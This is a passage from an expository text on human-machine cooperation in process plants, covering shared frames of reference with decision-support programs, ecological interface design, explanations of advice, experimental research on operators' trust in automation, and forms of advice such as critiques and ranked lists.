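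The same book describes a device that infused drugs during heart surgery. It sometimes delivered a drug when the doctors believed it was off, and its small display gave little sign of this. The doctors treated the resulting changes in patients' conditions by other means, without realising that the device had caused them. No patient was harmed.

Similarly, an operator at the distillation column who has not noticed that the top-tray temperature controller is drawing extra reflux might attribute the loss of liquid to a leak and send someone to look for it.

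The operator and the program need a common frame of reference, meaning a shared understanding of the situation, goals and plans. Their knowledge can differ in other ways. They can cooperate without the operator knowing the heat-transfer equations or the program having the contractor's name, but both need to be working on a loss of condensation, with the same order of priorities and the same next step.

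Human teams often maintain a common frame of reference without much effort. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe a hydraulic leak during the launch of a space shuttle. The controllers for the mechanical systems calculated that the leak was too slow to require an abort. The team then changed the order for shutting down the shuttle's auxiliary power units to learn more about the fault. Controllers for other systems overheard this on a shared audio channel, so nobody had to brief them separately. In later meetings, engineers and controllers could correct errors in each other's assessments.

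A support system usually has no access to the crew's conversations. It can register their control actions, but these don't always reveal the reasons behind them. An operator who cuts the feed might have diagnosed a condenser failure or might simply be responding to a full storage tank. Rasmussen and Goodstein added that the crew changes with every shift, while goals change with the market, regulations and maintenance. A program still using the previous shift's plan may therefore be working towards the wrong goal.

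### Faults outside the textbook

These gaps do little harm while a fault develops as the designers expected. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who diagnosed faults with an expert system. *Behind Human Error* cites the study to support two broader conclusions. Designers often build new technology around textbook cases, which may be too easy to show how well a person and a machine will handle a difficult problem together. Users then adapt the technology to their work in ways its designers did not anticipate.

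A user who only enters the readings that the program requests will have difficulty noticing when a case differs from the textbook. The program selects each test on the assumption that its current reasoning is right, so the readings may never reveal the fact that would contradict it. A user who reasons about the fault independently can notice that a requested test makes no sense and report the contradicting fact without being asked.

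In a nuclear plant, the loss of one clue can make a fault much harder to diagnose. In a pressurised water reactor, a steam generator passes heat from the reactor's cooling water to a separate steam circuit. If one of its tubes breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side, where radiation monitors allow the crew to identify the break almost at once. But if a power failure just before the break has cut off the flow of air or water to the monitors, the crew first sees low level and low pressure, which fit several kinds of leak. The remaining clue, an unusually high water level in one steam generator, takes time to appear.

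*Behind Human Error* reports that diagnosis took much longer without the radiation signal, both in real accidents and when experienced crews faced simulated ones. An expert system that relies on the monitors could easily misdiagnose the accident as another kind of leak. An operator who knows about the power failure also knows that the missing signal is not evidence, but this helps only if the operator can correct the program.

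Difficult faults also leave less time for such corrections. As a disturbance spreads, people have more to watch, more explanations to consider and more colleagues to inform. Woods and Patterson call this escalation, and they conclude from observations of real and simulated incidents in several fields that any extra work a support system creates comes when people are busiest. In the condenser case, the operator would have to tell the program about the contractors while dealing with a dozen alarms.

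### The common work space

AMANDA, the air traffic project that let controllers delegate tasks to the machine, was also meant to give both partners the same information about the problem. Its common work space is a display on which the controller and the support system both post and revise problems, constraints and plans. Millot and Vanderhaegen compare it to a blackboard. The support system can also send instructions to the aircraft.

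For the condenser, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | Posted by | Use to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| The condenser has lost most of its capacity | Program | The operator can check or dispute the diagnosis |
| Contractors are working on the cooling-water line | Operator | The program gives more weight to a cooling fault |
| Nobody can reach the pump for ten minutes | Operator | The program drops plans that depend on a quick repair |
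| Keep the column running if this is safe | Operator | The program looks for a reduced load before proposing a shutdown |
| Cut the feed and steam, then the reflux and product | Program | The operator can change the plan before it starts |

The work space mainly helps the operator and the program track each other's goals. The operator can also enter local knowledge there, but this is useful only if the program includes it in its calculations.

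Millot and Vanderhaegen report that the AMANDA display made it easier to manage interference when controllers were anticipating conflicts between aircraft, and improved the quality of the controllers' work. They also list the need for a common frame of reference among the main results of the Valenciennes air traffic experiments. They give no figures for the AMANDA results, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

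Such a display may be harder to build for a process plant. A conflict between two aircraft is a distinct item that both partners can identify, and it ends when the aircraft have passed each other. A failed condenser affects the pressure, the drum, the top temperature and the product, and an operator may reasonably see these as one problem or four. Posting entries also takes time. The program could save some of it by drafting an entry from the operator's actions, such as "You are saving liquid in the drum", and letting the operator correct it.

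The operator and the program can also share a frame of reference that is wrong. If the operator mistakenly enters warm cooling water as the diagnosis and the program plans accordingly, they will cooperate smoothly and may not notice the error until the column trips.

### Displays that show the process

Another approach is to show operators the machine's model. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed this into a method called ecological interface design. Designers use the means-ends hierarchy to identify the physical and functional constraints on a process, then draw a display that shows when any of them is violated. The operator can see what the process is doing without first accepting a diagnosis.

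At the column, such a display would show the balance of liquid in the reflux drum. No instrument needs to measure how fast the vapour is condensing, because the program can calculate it by rearranging the drum's balance:

F = R + D + dM/dt

If the normal flow through the drum is defined as 100, the reflux (R) and the product (D) together still carry away 100. If the drum is losing liquid at a rate of 67 (dM/dt = −67), only 33 can be condensing. One pair of bars could show 100 leaving the drum and 33 entering it, and a second pair could show 100 units of vapour arriving at the condenser and 33 turning to liquid. The operator sees that the rising pressure and the falling level have the same origin, and can follow the links down to the condenser and the cooling valve.

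Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted displays of this kind partly to make experienced operators slow down. They wanted the display to help operators recognise when a shortcut on the decision ladder is risky, and to let them check the program's results against their own observations.

This approach narrows the gap between the operator and the machine's model. The upper levels of the hierarchy can also show what a function is for, although designers still have to supply the specific reason for a trip limit. The display gives the program no information about the contractors or what the operator intends to do next. The display also depends on the sensors. If the drum-level reading sticks, dM/dt appears to be zero and the display shows 100 units condensing. Only the rising pressure would then suggest that something is wrong.

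### The intelligent interfaces of Valenciennes

Researchers at Valenciennes also tried adapting the display to the person using it. Kolski, Le Strugeon and Tendjaoui (1993), in *Implementation of AI Techniques for "Intelligent" Interface Development*, describe an expert system called the Decisional Module of Imagery. It sits between the programs that produce advice and the operator's screen, and uses 335 rules to decide what to display, when and in what form.

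The rules take account of the state of the process, the severity of the situation, the operator's task and requests, and what is already on the screen. They also take account of the operator's skill level, which is classed as unskilled, experienced or expert. An unskilled operator who questions advice gets a more detailed justification than an expert would. During an uncommon fault, the module can suppress alarms that affect neither production nor safety. If the situation is getting worse and the operator cannot agree with the program on a plan, the justification appears automatically in a second window.

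When the condenser is failing, an expert might need to be shown only that condensation has dropped to a third of normal, while a novice might also need a reminder that cutting the steam will not stop the drum from emptying.

An explanation also has to use words that operators recognise. Kolski, Tendjaoui and Millot (1992), in *A Process Method for the Design of "Intelligent" Man-Machine Interfaces*, begin their design method by analysing the process and the people who run it, including the operators' terms and preferred tools. A program might report the fault as "reduced overall heat-transfer coefficient", while the crew would say that the condenser is fouled. The crew's term is easier to understand but more specific, because fouling is only one possible cause of poor heat transfer. A designer has to choose terms that are both familiar and accurate.

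The module's description of the operator is crude, since someone may be an expert on the reactor and a novice on the distillation column. The module also selects displays by the operator's task and skill level, which don't reveal what the operator believes. If an experienced operator has mistaken the condenser failure for warm cooling water, the module cannot detect this directly and may omit the detail that would expose the error. Kolski and colleagues reported a first technical validation on a laboratory platform with a simulated process. This kind of validation can show that the rules select the intended displays, but trials with operators are needed to show whether those displays improve decisions.

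### Why early explanations failed

Many developers of expert systems hoped to close the knowledge gap by having the program explain its conclusions. The simplest explanation was a list of the rules the program had applied. Woods and Patterson argue that such explanations failed in dynamic situations because the program worked out its answer alone and then justified it all at once.

By the time the explanation appeared, the fault had developed further and the operator was busy with its consequences. The program did not adjust the length or timing of its message to what the operator was doing. Its text was also separate from the displays the operator was using, so comparing the two was an extra task. Many users ignored the system. For this general pattern, Woods and Patterson cite *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991), a review of NASA's intelligent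 systems for managing faults. They add that the nuclear industry had abandoned an earlier attempt to automate diagnosis in the 1980s, after the systems added to the flood of data during a fault.

The pattern recurred in several fields, which makes it more credible. But the evidence comes from case studies, which cannot separate the effect of a poor explanation from that of a poor diagnosis or an awkward screen. Operators may have ignored some systems because the advice itself was not useful.

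*Behind Human Error* describes a screen on which the number for a reading changed colour when a program detected a problem, turning red during testing and purple after a diagnosis. The operator could see from the colour that the program had found something abnormal, but had to search through other windows to learn what was wrong with the reading or why it mattered.

Studies of human advisers suggest a better model. Woods cites work by Alty and Coombs, who found that advisers largely controlled the consultations that went badly. The adviser asked for specific information, thought about it and announced a solution, with little explanation of how he had reached it. Woods and Patterson note that people who solve a problem together tend to explain the basis for their assessments as they go. A program could do the same by first reporting that the drum is losing liquid, then that warm water does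 not explain the loss, and only later proposing a change in load. The operator could object at each stage.

### Can an explanation expose wrong advice?

Developers often judged an explanation by whether users accepted the advice more readily. Woods objected to treating acceptance as the goal and asked instead how people's ability to detect a machine's mistakes varies with their expertise and the type of explanation.

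To see why acceptance can mislead, suppose a program gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table compares three invented cases.

| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted | Total mistakes by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 | 20 |
| Persuasive | 76 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 93 | 21 |
| Checkable | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 | 14 |

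Mistakes include both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 84 to 93 but slightly increases the operator's mistakes. The checkable explanation lowers acceptance and leads to far fewer mistakes. An experiment that never gives wrong advice would favour the persuasive explanation. A fair trial would give trained operators some wrong advice without warning them, then record both kinds of mistake and how long each decision took.

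At the column, suppose the program recommends cutting the load to half. A useful explanation might read:

> The condenser is turning only a third of the normal amount of vapour into liquid. The cooling valve is fully open and the water is at its normal temperature, so warm water is not the cause. The steam flow is normal, so the column is not boiling too hard. The drum will reach its trip limit in six minutes, before the pressure does. The proposed action is to cut the feed, steam, reflux and product to half. This assumes that the drum-level reading is correct and does not take current maintenance work into account.

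The advice is wrong, and the operator can work this out from the explanation. Half the normal vapour is still more than the third that the condenser can handle, so the pressure will keep rising. The drum will also keep emptying, because half the normal flow leaves it while only a third enters. By the simplified balances, the operator has to cut the load to about a third or shut the column down. The exact figure would differ somewhat, because condensation changes with temperature and the column takes time to respond to a cut in feed.

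A list of rules would have hidden the error. Each step in "The pressure is high, the cooling valve is open and the drum level is falling, so reduce the load" is correct, but none includes an amount that the operator could compare with the condenser's remaining capacity.

The figures have to come from the plant's instruments and a calculation that the operator can trace. A language model could put them into readable sentences, but if it also generated the figures, they might fit the advice better than the actual state of the column. The last sentence of the explanation is also important because it prompts the operator to mention the contractors, who may be able to say whether they have closed a valve on the cooling-water line.

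## Trust and reliance

Checking an explanation takes time, and with six minutes left before the column trips, the operator's decision may depend on whether they trust the program. Trust is the operator's belief that a machine will do its task well. Self-confidence is the operator's belief that they can do the task well by hand. Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving a controller in automatic or following a program's advice. Millot and Vanderhaegen's need-to-cooperate includes both beliefs, but an operator can hold either one and still act against it.

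*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, explains how trust in a machine can lead to reliance on it. Information about the machine leads to beliefs about it, beliefs to an attitude, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to an action if circumstances allow. Lee and See use the word "trust" only for the attitude, which includes feelings about the machine as well as beliefs. A heavy workload, a lack of time or the effort of switching the machine on can each prevent trust from leading to reliance.

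Operators don't always use a program in proportion to how much they trust it, so a log of control actions can be a misleading measure of trust. For example, a program might be able to coordinate cuts in feed, steam and reflux when the condenser fails. One operator trusts it completely but makes the cuts by hand because setting up the program takes three minutes. Another considers it unreliable but switches it on because a dozen alarms need attention and nobody else is free. The log would wrongly suggest that the second operator trusts the program more.

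### Trust that fits the machine

An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's competence. If a system diagnoses 80% of faults correctly, an operator who expects it to be right about 80% of the time has calibrated trust. One who expects 95% over-trusts the system, and one who expects 50% under-trusts it.

Relying too much or too little on automation has had practical consequences. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits.

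An operator whose trust is right on average can still trust the machine at the wrong moments. Lee and See therefore consider resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of competence. Resolution is poor if the operator's trust barely changes when a program's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. They also consider specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function. An operator with specific trust might accept the program's estimate of how long the drum will last but check its diagnosis.

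### The pasteurisation experiments

Most of the early evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Neville Moray conducted with Bonnie Muir and with John Lee on a simulated pasteurisation plant. The simulation represents a small process plant, so its results are easier to apply to refineries than results from air traffic control.

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a rebuilt version of a milk-heating task. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as product. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the vat. The participant tries to make as much product as possible without letting the vat run empty.

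In Lee and Moray's (1992) experiment, participants could run each of two pumps and a heater automatically or manually. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training. Pump faults appeared on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply at both faults.

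### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it in a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on the scale from 1 to 10, and t is the current trial. Each trial lasted about six minutes. P is the combined output of the operator and the automation, as a percentage of the best possible output. F is a code for how far a faulty pump strays from its setting. Codes 1 to 4 stand for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%, and F is 0 when the pump works properly. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives the general form of the equation, which adds a random term.

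The first coefficient means that 57% of the previous trial's trust carries over. Lee and Moray found that adding information from earlier trials did not improve the fit.

Suppose output has been steady at 80% for a long time. The equation then puts trust at 9.1. Now the pump develops a 30% error and output falls to 70%:

T = 0.570 × 9.11 − 0.740 × 3 + 0.062 × 70 − 0.013 × 80 ≈ 6.3

The table continues the calculation for a fault that disappears after one trial, with output returning to 80%, and for one that persists, with output staying at 70%.

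| Trial | Trust if the fault disappears | Trust if the fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault appears | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| One trial later | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| Two trials later | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| Three trials later | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Four trials later | 9.0 | 5.0 |

After a brief fault, most of the trust returns in the next trial and the rest takes several more. With a lasting fault, trust keeps falling for a while even though the pump gets no worse. If the operator then learns to work around the fault and brings output back to 80%, the equation predicts a partial recovery, to about 6.0. According to Jieun Lee, trust in the 1992 experiment partly recovered while a fault continued.

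Because the equation is linear, its predictions can exceed the maximum of the trust scale. At a steady output of 90%, it predicts a trust of 10.3 out of 10. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) notes that such predictions have to be cut off at the maximum. The paper's own nonlinear model, in which trust settles over repeated interactions, predicted participants' ratings better.

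The six-minute trials also limit what the equation can describe. The whole condenser emergency lasts about as long as two trials, so the equation is better suited to changes in trust over a shift than in the minutes before a trip.

### Trust set against self-confidence

Trust alone does not predict whether someone will use the automation. Lee and Moray published a second equation in 1994 that compares trust with self-confidence. In simplified notation,

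A(t) = φ A(t−1) + a [T(t) − S(t)] + b B + random variation

A is the share of the work left to the automatic controller, S is self-confidence, and B is the person's general bias for or against automation. The weights φ, a and b determine how much each term counts. Raeth and Reising tested the equation with weights they chose to represent experienced and inexperienced pilots, so these weights provide no evidence about plant operators.

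Suppose a lasting pump fault has lowered two operators' trust in the pump controller to 5. One operator rates their ability to run the pump by hand at 7, so trust minus self-confidence is −2, which favours manual control. The other, a novice, rates their ability at 3, so the difference is +2 and the novice tends to keep using the controller, even though both operators consider it mediocre.

John Lee's dissertation behind this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used each automatic controller. A further experiment with different faults confirmed the model. But the model also includes individual biases and previous use, so trust and self-confidence do not account for all of the explained variation. For example, someone who stays in one mode most of the time is easy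 to predict from the previous trial.

Later research broadly supports the comparison. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research on automation that people can switch on and off. In those studies, trust and self-confidence together influenced whether people used the automation, but its accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not.

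Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, explain why people do not switch every time the balance tips. In their model, an operator's preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence, and the operator changes mode only when the preference passes a threshold. With both capabilities fully visible and no random variation, the model reduces to

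preference(n) = 0.5 × preference(n−1) + 0.5 × (C_A − C_M)

where C_A and C_M are the capabilities of automatic and manual control. Gao and Lee used a threshold of 0.27 in either direction.

Suppose automatic control has a capability of 0.9 and manual control 0.6, so the operator's preference for automatic control settles at 0.3. A fault then cuts the capability of automatic control to 0.2. The preference falls to −0.05, −0.23 and then −0.31, and the operator switches to manual at the third step. The operator returns to automatic control only when the preference passes +0.27, which takes five steps after a complete repair. If the repair restores automatic control to only 0.8, the preference never rises above 0.2, and the operator stays in manual even though automatic control is better.

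Gao and Lee compared their full model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser for 38 trials of four minutes each. Faults sometimes affected the automatic controls and sometimes the manual ones, and grew over successive trials. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance. Gao and Lee chose its settings partly to fit these data, so testing whether it can predict reliance would require new data. People usually spent an entire trial in one mode, which does support a threshold.

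### Staying in manual

Operators seem less ready to abandon failing manual control than failing automatic control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, introduced disturbances that made a pasteuriser hard to control by hand. Very few operators switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. When faults instead made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual.

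Lee and Moray concluded that the operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. Effort does not explain this bias, because engaging the automation took as many keystrokes as entering a manual command. The bias may be partly because operators using manual control see the results of their own actions but get no new evidence of how well the automatic controller would cope.

This bias may depend on the set-up. Gao and Lee found that their participants leaned towards automatic control, but each trial began in automatic. The choice between automatic and manual control may also be less clear in a real plant, because one disturbance can affect both. For example, a stuck drum-level sensor would mislead both an automatic controller and an operator.

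The finding matters because accident prevention usually focuses on over-trust in automation. An operator who is losing control of a distillation column while adjusting its reflux by hand may trust the automation appropriately but be too confident in their own ability to recover.

### Signs of incompetence

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, ran two experiments on the pasteuriser to find out what affects operators' trust. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. For example, an operator might lose trust in a reflux controller that makes small, sudden valve movements, even if the drum level stays steady.

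When operators distrusted one function of a component, they also lost some trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the same plant. This is encouraging for control rooms that use several programs, because operators who distrust one may still trust the others. It is less clear how distrust would spread within a single language-model assistant that diagnoses faults, retrieves procedures and calculates feed rates. Operators might treat it as one component, so that a mistake in retrieving a procedure lowers their trust in its diagnoses.

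Operators used automation they trusted and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored trusted automation less, and operators in John Lee's fourth experiment checked untrusted automation more often. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it gives an operator who over-trusts a controller fewer chances to notice the mistakes that would show the trust is misplaced.

Muir and Moray drew on theories that divide trust between people into three parts. Applied to a machine, predictability is the consistency of its actions, dependability is how far an operator can count on it, and faith is the expectation that it will cope with situations nobody has seen yet. Their experiment suggested that faith best predicted overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected from those theories.

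### The replication

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and did not find that sequence. Dependability was the best predictor of trust. The entry *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's online atlas of replications records the attempt as failed.

Jieun Lee's thesis gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan trained until they scored at least 80% over four runs, then ran nine versions of the plant four times each. The pump could respond exactly, deliver 10% too much or vary at random. Its display could be accurate, read 10% too high or vary at random. Three students let the vat run empty and crashed the plant, which left nine for the analysis.

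| Finding in 1996 | Result in the replication |
|---|---|
| People use automation they trust | Supported, with a correlation of 0.31 |
| Errors lower trust | Supported for random display errors, but not clearly for pump errors |
| Perceived competence explains trust best | Not supported; responsibility usually did better |
| Faith predicts trust first | Not supported; dependability did so at every stage |
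| Distrust does not reach independent components | Not tested |
| People monitor trusted automation less | Not tested |

Responsibility here means how well the pump did its job in the plant, such as keeping the vat at the right level. The students' ratings of competence and responsibility correlated so closely (0.79 overall) that the experiment could hardly separate them.

In Jieun Lee's study, dependability accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust at the four stages examined, but the study had only nine participants, and the questions on trust and dependability overlapped. Participants rated how far they trusted the pump and, for dependability, answered "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" People are likely to give nearly the same number for both, so the result may reflect the wording as much as the growth of trust.

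The link between trust and use is also less certain than the correlation suggests, because the 324 runs came from nine people, six of whom used only one mode throughout. Differences between people could therefore produce much of the correlation, even if nobody changed mode because their trust had changed.

The students left the pump in automatic for about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original experiment, and Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation. Some students did not notice the pump errors, possibly because the plant ran at lower flow rates than in the original. The errors may have had a small effect only because they were hard to see.

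The sequence from faith to predictability is therefore a poor basis for designing a support system. The broader findings, that visible errors reduce trust and that operators tend to use a system more when they trust it more, have better support because John Lee's experiments agree with them. The evidence for a limit on how far distrust spreads comes only from the 1996 experiments.

### From controllers to advisers

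In the pasteuriser, an operator who sets a pump to a certain flow can see within minutes whether it delivers that flow. Mistakes in advice are much harder to see. Suppose a program diagnoses a failed condenser and recommends cutting the load. If the operator cuts the load and the column does not trip, the operator cannot tell from the screen whether the advice prevented a trip or there was no serious fault.

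Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can judge without using it from automation they have to engage first. An advisory program is harder to judge than this distinction suggests, because operators can read its diagnosis without following it but still not know whether it is correct. If the program is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and the operator learns of only five of these errors, it will seem 95% accurate. The operator will then trust it too much, even though 95% is a reasonable estimate from the evidence available.

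Yang and colleagues tested trust in an adviser directly, though they used a memory task rather than process control. Seventy-five people, mostly young adults, each had 40 attempts to pick out a picture they had seen before. In each attempt, they chose a picture, received a recommendation from a program that was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the program.

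As with the pasteuriser, failures changed trust more than successes did. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong, and a correct one raised it more when the person's first choice had been wrong. An operator who catches a mistaken diagnosis may therefore lose less trust in the program than one who follows it and trips the column, even though the program made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues' participants also learned the correct answer within seconds, 40 times in a row, whereas operators may wait weeks for an inspection report.

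Later models allow for the unequal effects of success and failure. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations for a supervisor's trust, with coefficients specific to each supervisor. In principle, engineers could use such a model to estimate an operator's trust in a machine-learning adviser. However, the model needs the machine's performance as an input, and in a plant this is often unknown until long after the advice is given. CERN's planned language-model assistant would collect operators' ratings of its suggestions, but these ratings would partly reflect the operators' trust, so they would not be an independent measure of performance.

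Language models can phrase any advice persuasively. Lee and See describe research in which dominant people preferred a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred more tentative wording. Neither preference reflects how accurate the advice is. A plant could reduce this problem by tying words such as "likely" to fixed probability ranges that the language model cannot change.

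People who work in control rooms may also judge machines differently from students. In *Trust*, Ashleigh and Stanton (2001) interviewed a small sample of control engineers at two energy distribution companies. They used the repertory grid, a technique in which people compare examples and explain in their own words how they differ. The engineers produced 60 descriptions of what matters for trust in their own team, in other teams and in technology, which the researchers reduced to 13 core ideas about emotions, thinking or behaviour. The engineers largely agreed on what was important, but they trusted their own team, other teams and technology to different degrees. Control room staff therefore already have ideas about what makes a colleague trustworthy when a decision-support system is introduced.

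For experienced British railway signallers, who supervise a system that sets routes automatically, understanding the automation was the strongest element of trust, ahead of its reliability and competence. In this they differed from the usual laboratory participants. When a machine seldom fails, operators may learn little from its record about what it will do next, so they need to know how it works.

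### Showing confidence

A program can help operators adjust their trust from case to case by displaying a probability with each conclusion. The influence diagram described earlier put the chance of a failed condenser at about 67% once the drum level was falling. An operator who sees this figure has more reason to look for another cause than one who sees 99%.

The probability has to be accurate, however. Among 30 past cases in which the program gave a probability of about 67% that the condenser had failed, it should have failed in roughly 20. If it failed in only 12, engineers should correct the figure to about 40% before anyone sees it.

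Even a confidence figure with a good record can mislead when a sensor fails or the real cause is missing from the model. In the earlier example of the stuck drum-level sensor, a confidence display would have reassured the operator just when they most needed to question the system. It would be safer to show the figure next to the readings it depends on, and to hide it when statistical monitoring detects an unfamiliar state.

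Gao and Lee's data indirectly support making a system's condition easier to perceive. Some participants heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the system, while others heard unrelated noise. Those who heard the informative sound calibrated their trust better. But the sound carried information about the plant, so a percentage next to a diagnosis may not work as well.

### Showing past performance by type of situation

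A decision aid can have a high overall success rate and still perform badly in some cases. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes an approach that treats trust in a decision aid as the probability that the aid is correct in a given situation. On this view, people usually go wrong more by failing to understand when the aid performs well or badly than by consistently trusting it too much or too little.

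| Situation | Past cases | Correct diagnoses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component has failed | 90 | 86 | 96% |
| Two components have failed together | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All cases | 100 | 90 | 90% |

An operator who knows only the overall rate will trust the program slightly too little in ordinary cases and far too much when two components fail together. Knowing the separate rate for each kind of case corrects both errors.

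If a system has made four correct diagnoses out of ten, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Operators usually need a system's record most in rare situations, for which there are few past cases. Simulated faults can add cases, but only of the kinds that engineers thought of.

The operator also has to know which row applies, but may need the program's diagnosis to tell whether one component or two have failed. Designers can avoid this problem by grouping past cases by conditions operators can see beforehand, such as whether the plant is starting up, a controller is in manual, or related sensors disagree.

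### Training on failures

Operators can also learn a program's weaknesses by seeing it fail in a simulator. The trust equation suggests that a single demonstration will not be enough. In the worked case, a brief fault lowered trust by almost three points, but the effect had nearly disappeared four trials later. Trainees need to learn which conditions make the program fail, not just to trust it less, because an operator who distrusts every recommendation has replaced over-trust with under-trust.

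Teaching drivers about automation can have unintended effects. Jieun Lee reviews two studies in which drivers who learned about an automated car's limits beforehand trusted it less at first, and another in which a detailed description led drivers to trust it too much. Lower trust is an improvement only if drivers would otherwise have trusted the car too much, so researchers have to compare trust with the car's actual competence.

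For the distillation column, an instructor could run pairs of faults that look alike. In one, the condenser fails and the program diagnoses it correctly. In the other, the drum-level sensor also sticks and the program recommends waiting. The trainee decides each time whether to follow the advice, then learns the true cause.

Given Lee and Moray's finding about manual control, trainees also need an exercise in which their own control gets worse while the automatic controller still works. They would practise noticing this and handing over to it before the plant trips. To make this easier in a real emergency, the display could show an operator in manual what the automatic controller would do.

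## How and when advice is presented

A program can recommend an action as soon as an alarm sounds, or it can flag problems in the operator's plan once there is one. The diagnosis behind the advice may be the same, but the operator does different work in each case and is prone to different mistakes.

### Five forms of advice

Suppose the failing condenser can turn only a third of the normal vapour into liquid, and the reflux drum will reach its trip limit in six minutes. A program could advise the operator in any of these forms:

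| Form | What the program displays | Work left to the operator | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | "Cut the feed, steam, reflux and product to a third." | Judging the plan | Accepting a wrong plan because there is nothing to compare it with |
| Ranked list | "1. Reduce the load. 2. Shut down. 3. Wait." | Judging the order | Taking the top item without considering the rest |
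| Different options with their consequences | "A third of normal load: the column keeps running, with no margin if cooling gets worse. Half load: the drum lasts about 24 minutes. Shutdown: no danger from high pressure, and no output." | Weighing the consequences | Missing a better option that is not on the screen |
| Critique of the operator's plan to cut only the steam | "This will hold the pressure, but the drum will go on emptying." | Producing a plan | Taking a lack of criticism as approval |
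| Answer to "What if I halve the whole load?" | "The drum will last about 24 minutes instead of six." | Thinking of the right questions | Asking only about a favourite plan |

The 24 minutes comes from the drum's mass balance. With the normal flow again set at 100, the drum loses 67 at full load but only 17 at half load, so it lasts about four times as long. Half load gives someone another 18 minutes to restore the cooling, which the column still needs. An operator who sees only the recommendation to cut the load to a third would not know about this option.

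A single recommendation is the quickest to read, but it leads most directly to the double bind that Woods described, since the operator has to judge a solution without having worked on the problem. A ranked list gives the operator more options to consider but doesn't show how much better one is than the next. In the earlier cost example, reducing the load was $35,000 better than shutting down, but the list would look the same if the difference were $100. A program that ranks plans by score alone may also fill the list with nearly identical ones, such as loads of 31%, 32% and 33%.

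DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critiquing systems as programs that critique a user's partial or finished solution to a problem. They can work with limited knowledge, so they suit fields where nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge, or where users insist on making the decision themselves. For example, a program needs only a steam drum's mass balance to flag a plan to cut the steam flow alone. But without maintenance records, it will not flag a plan that relies on an out-of-service pump.

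### Three flight-planning tools

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compares several forms of advice in detail. In the study, 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience rerouted aircraft around storms. Each pilot trained on one of three tools, with ten pilots per tool, and then worked through the same four cases in the same order.

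The sketching tool let pilots explore what-if questions by drawing a route on a map, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. The route-on-request tool also let pilots set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer searched for the shortest route within them. The automatic tool had both functions and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, based on limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

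The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested the effect of a poor suggestion. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. A western route was safer. Pilots who asked the computer for a route with no turbulence or precipitation got the eastern one, while those who allowed a little of each got the western one.

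| Tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one general direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

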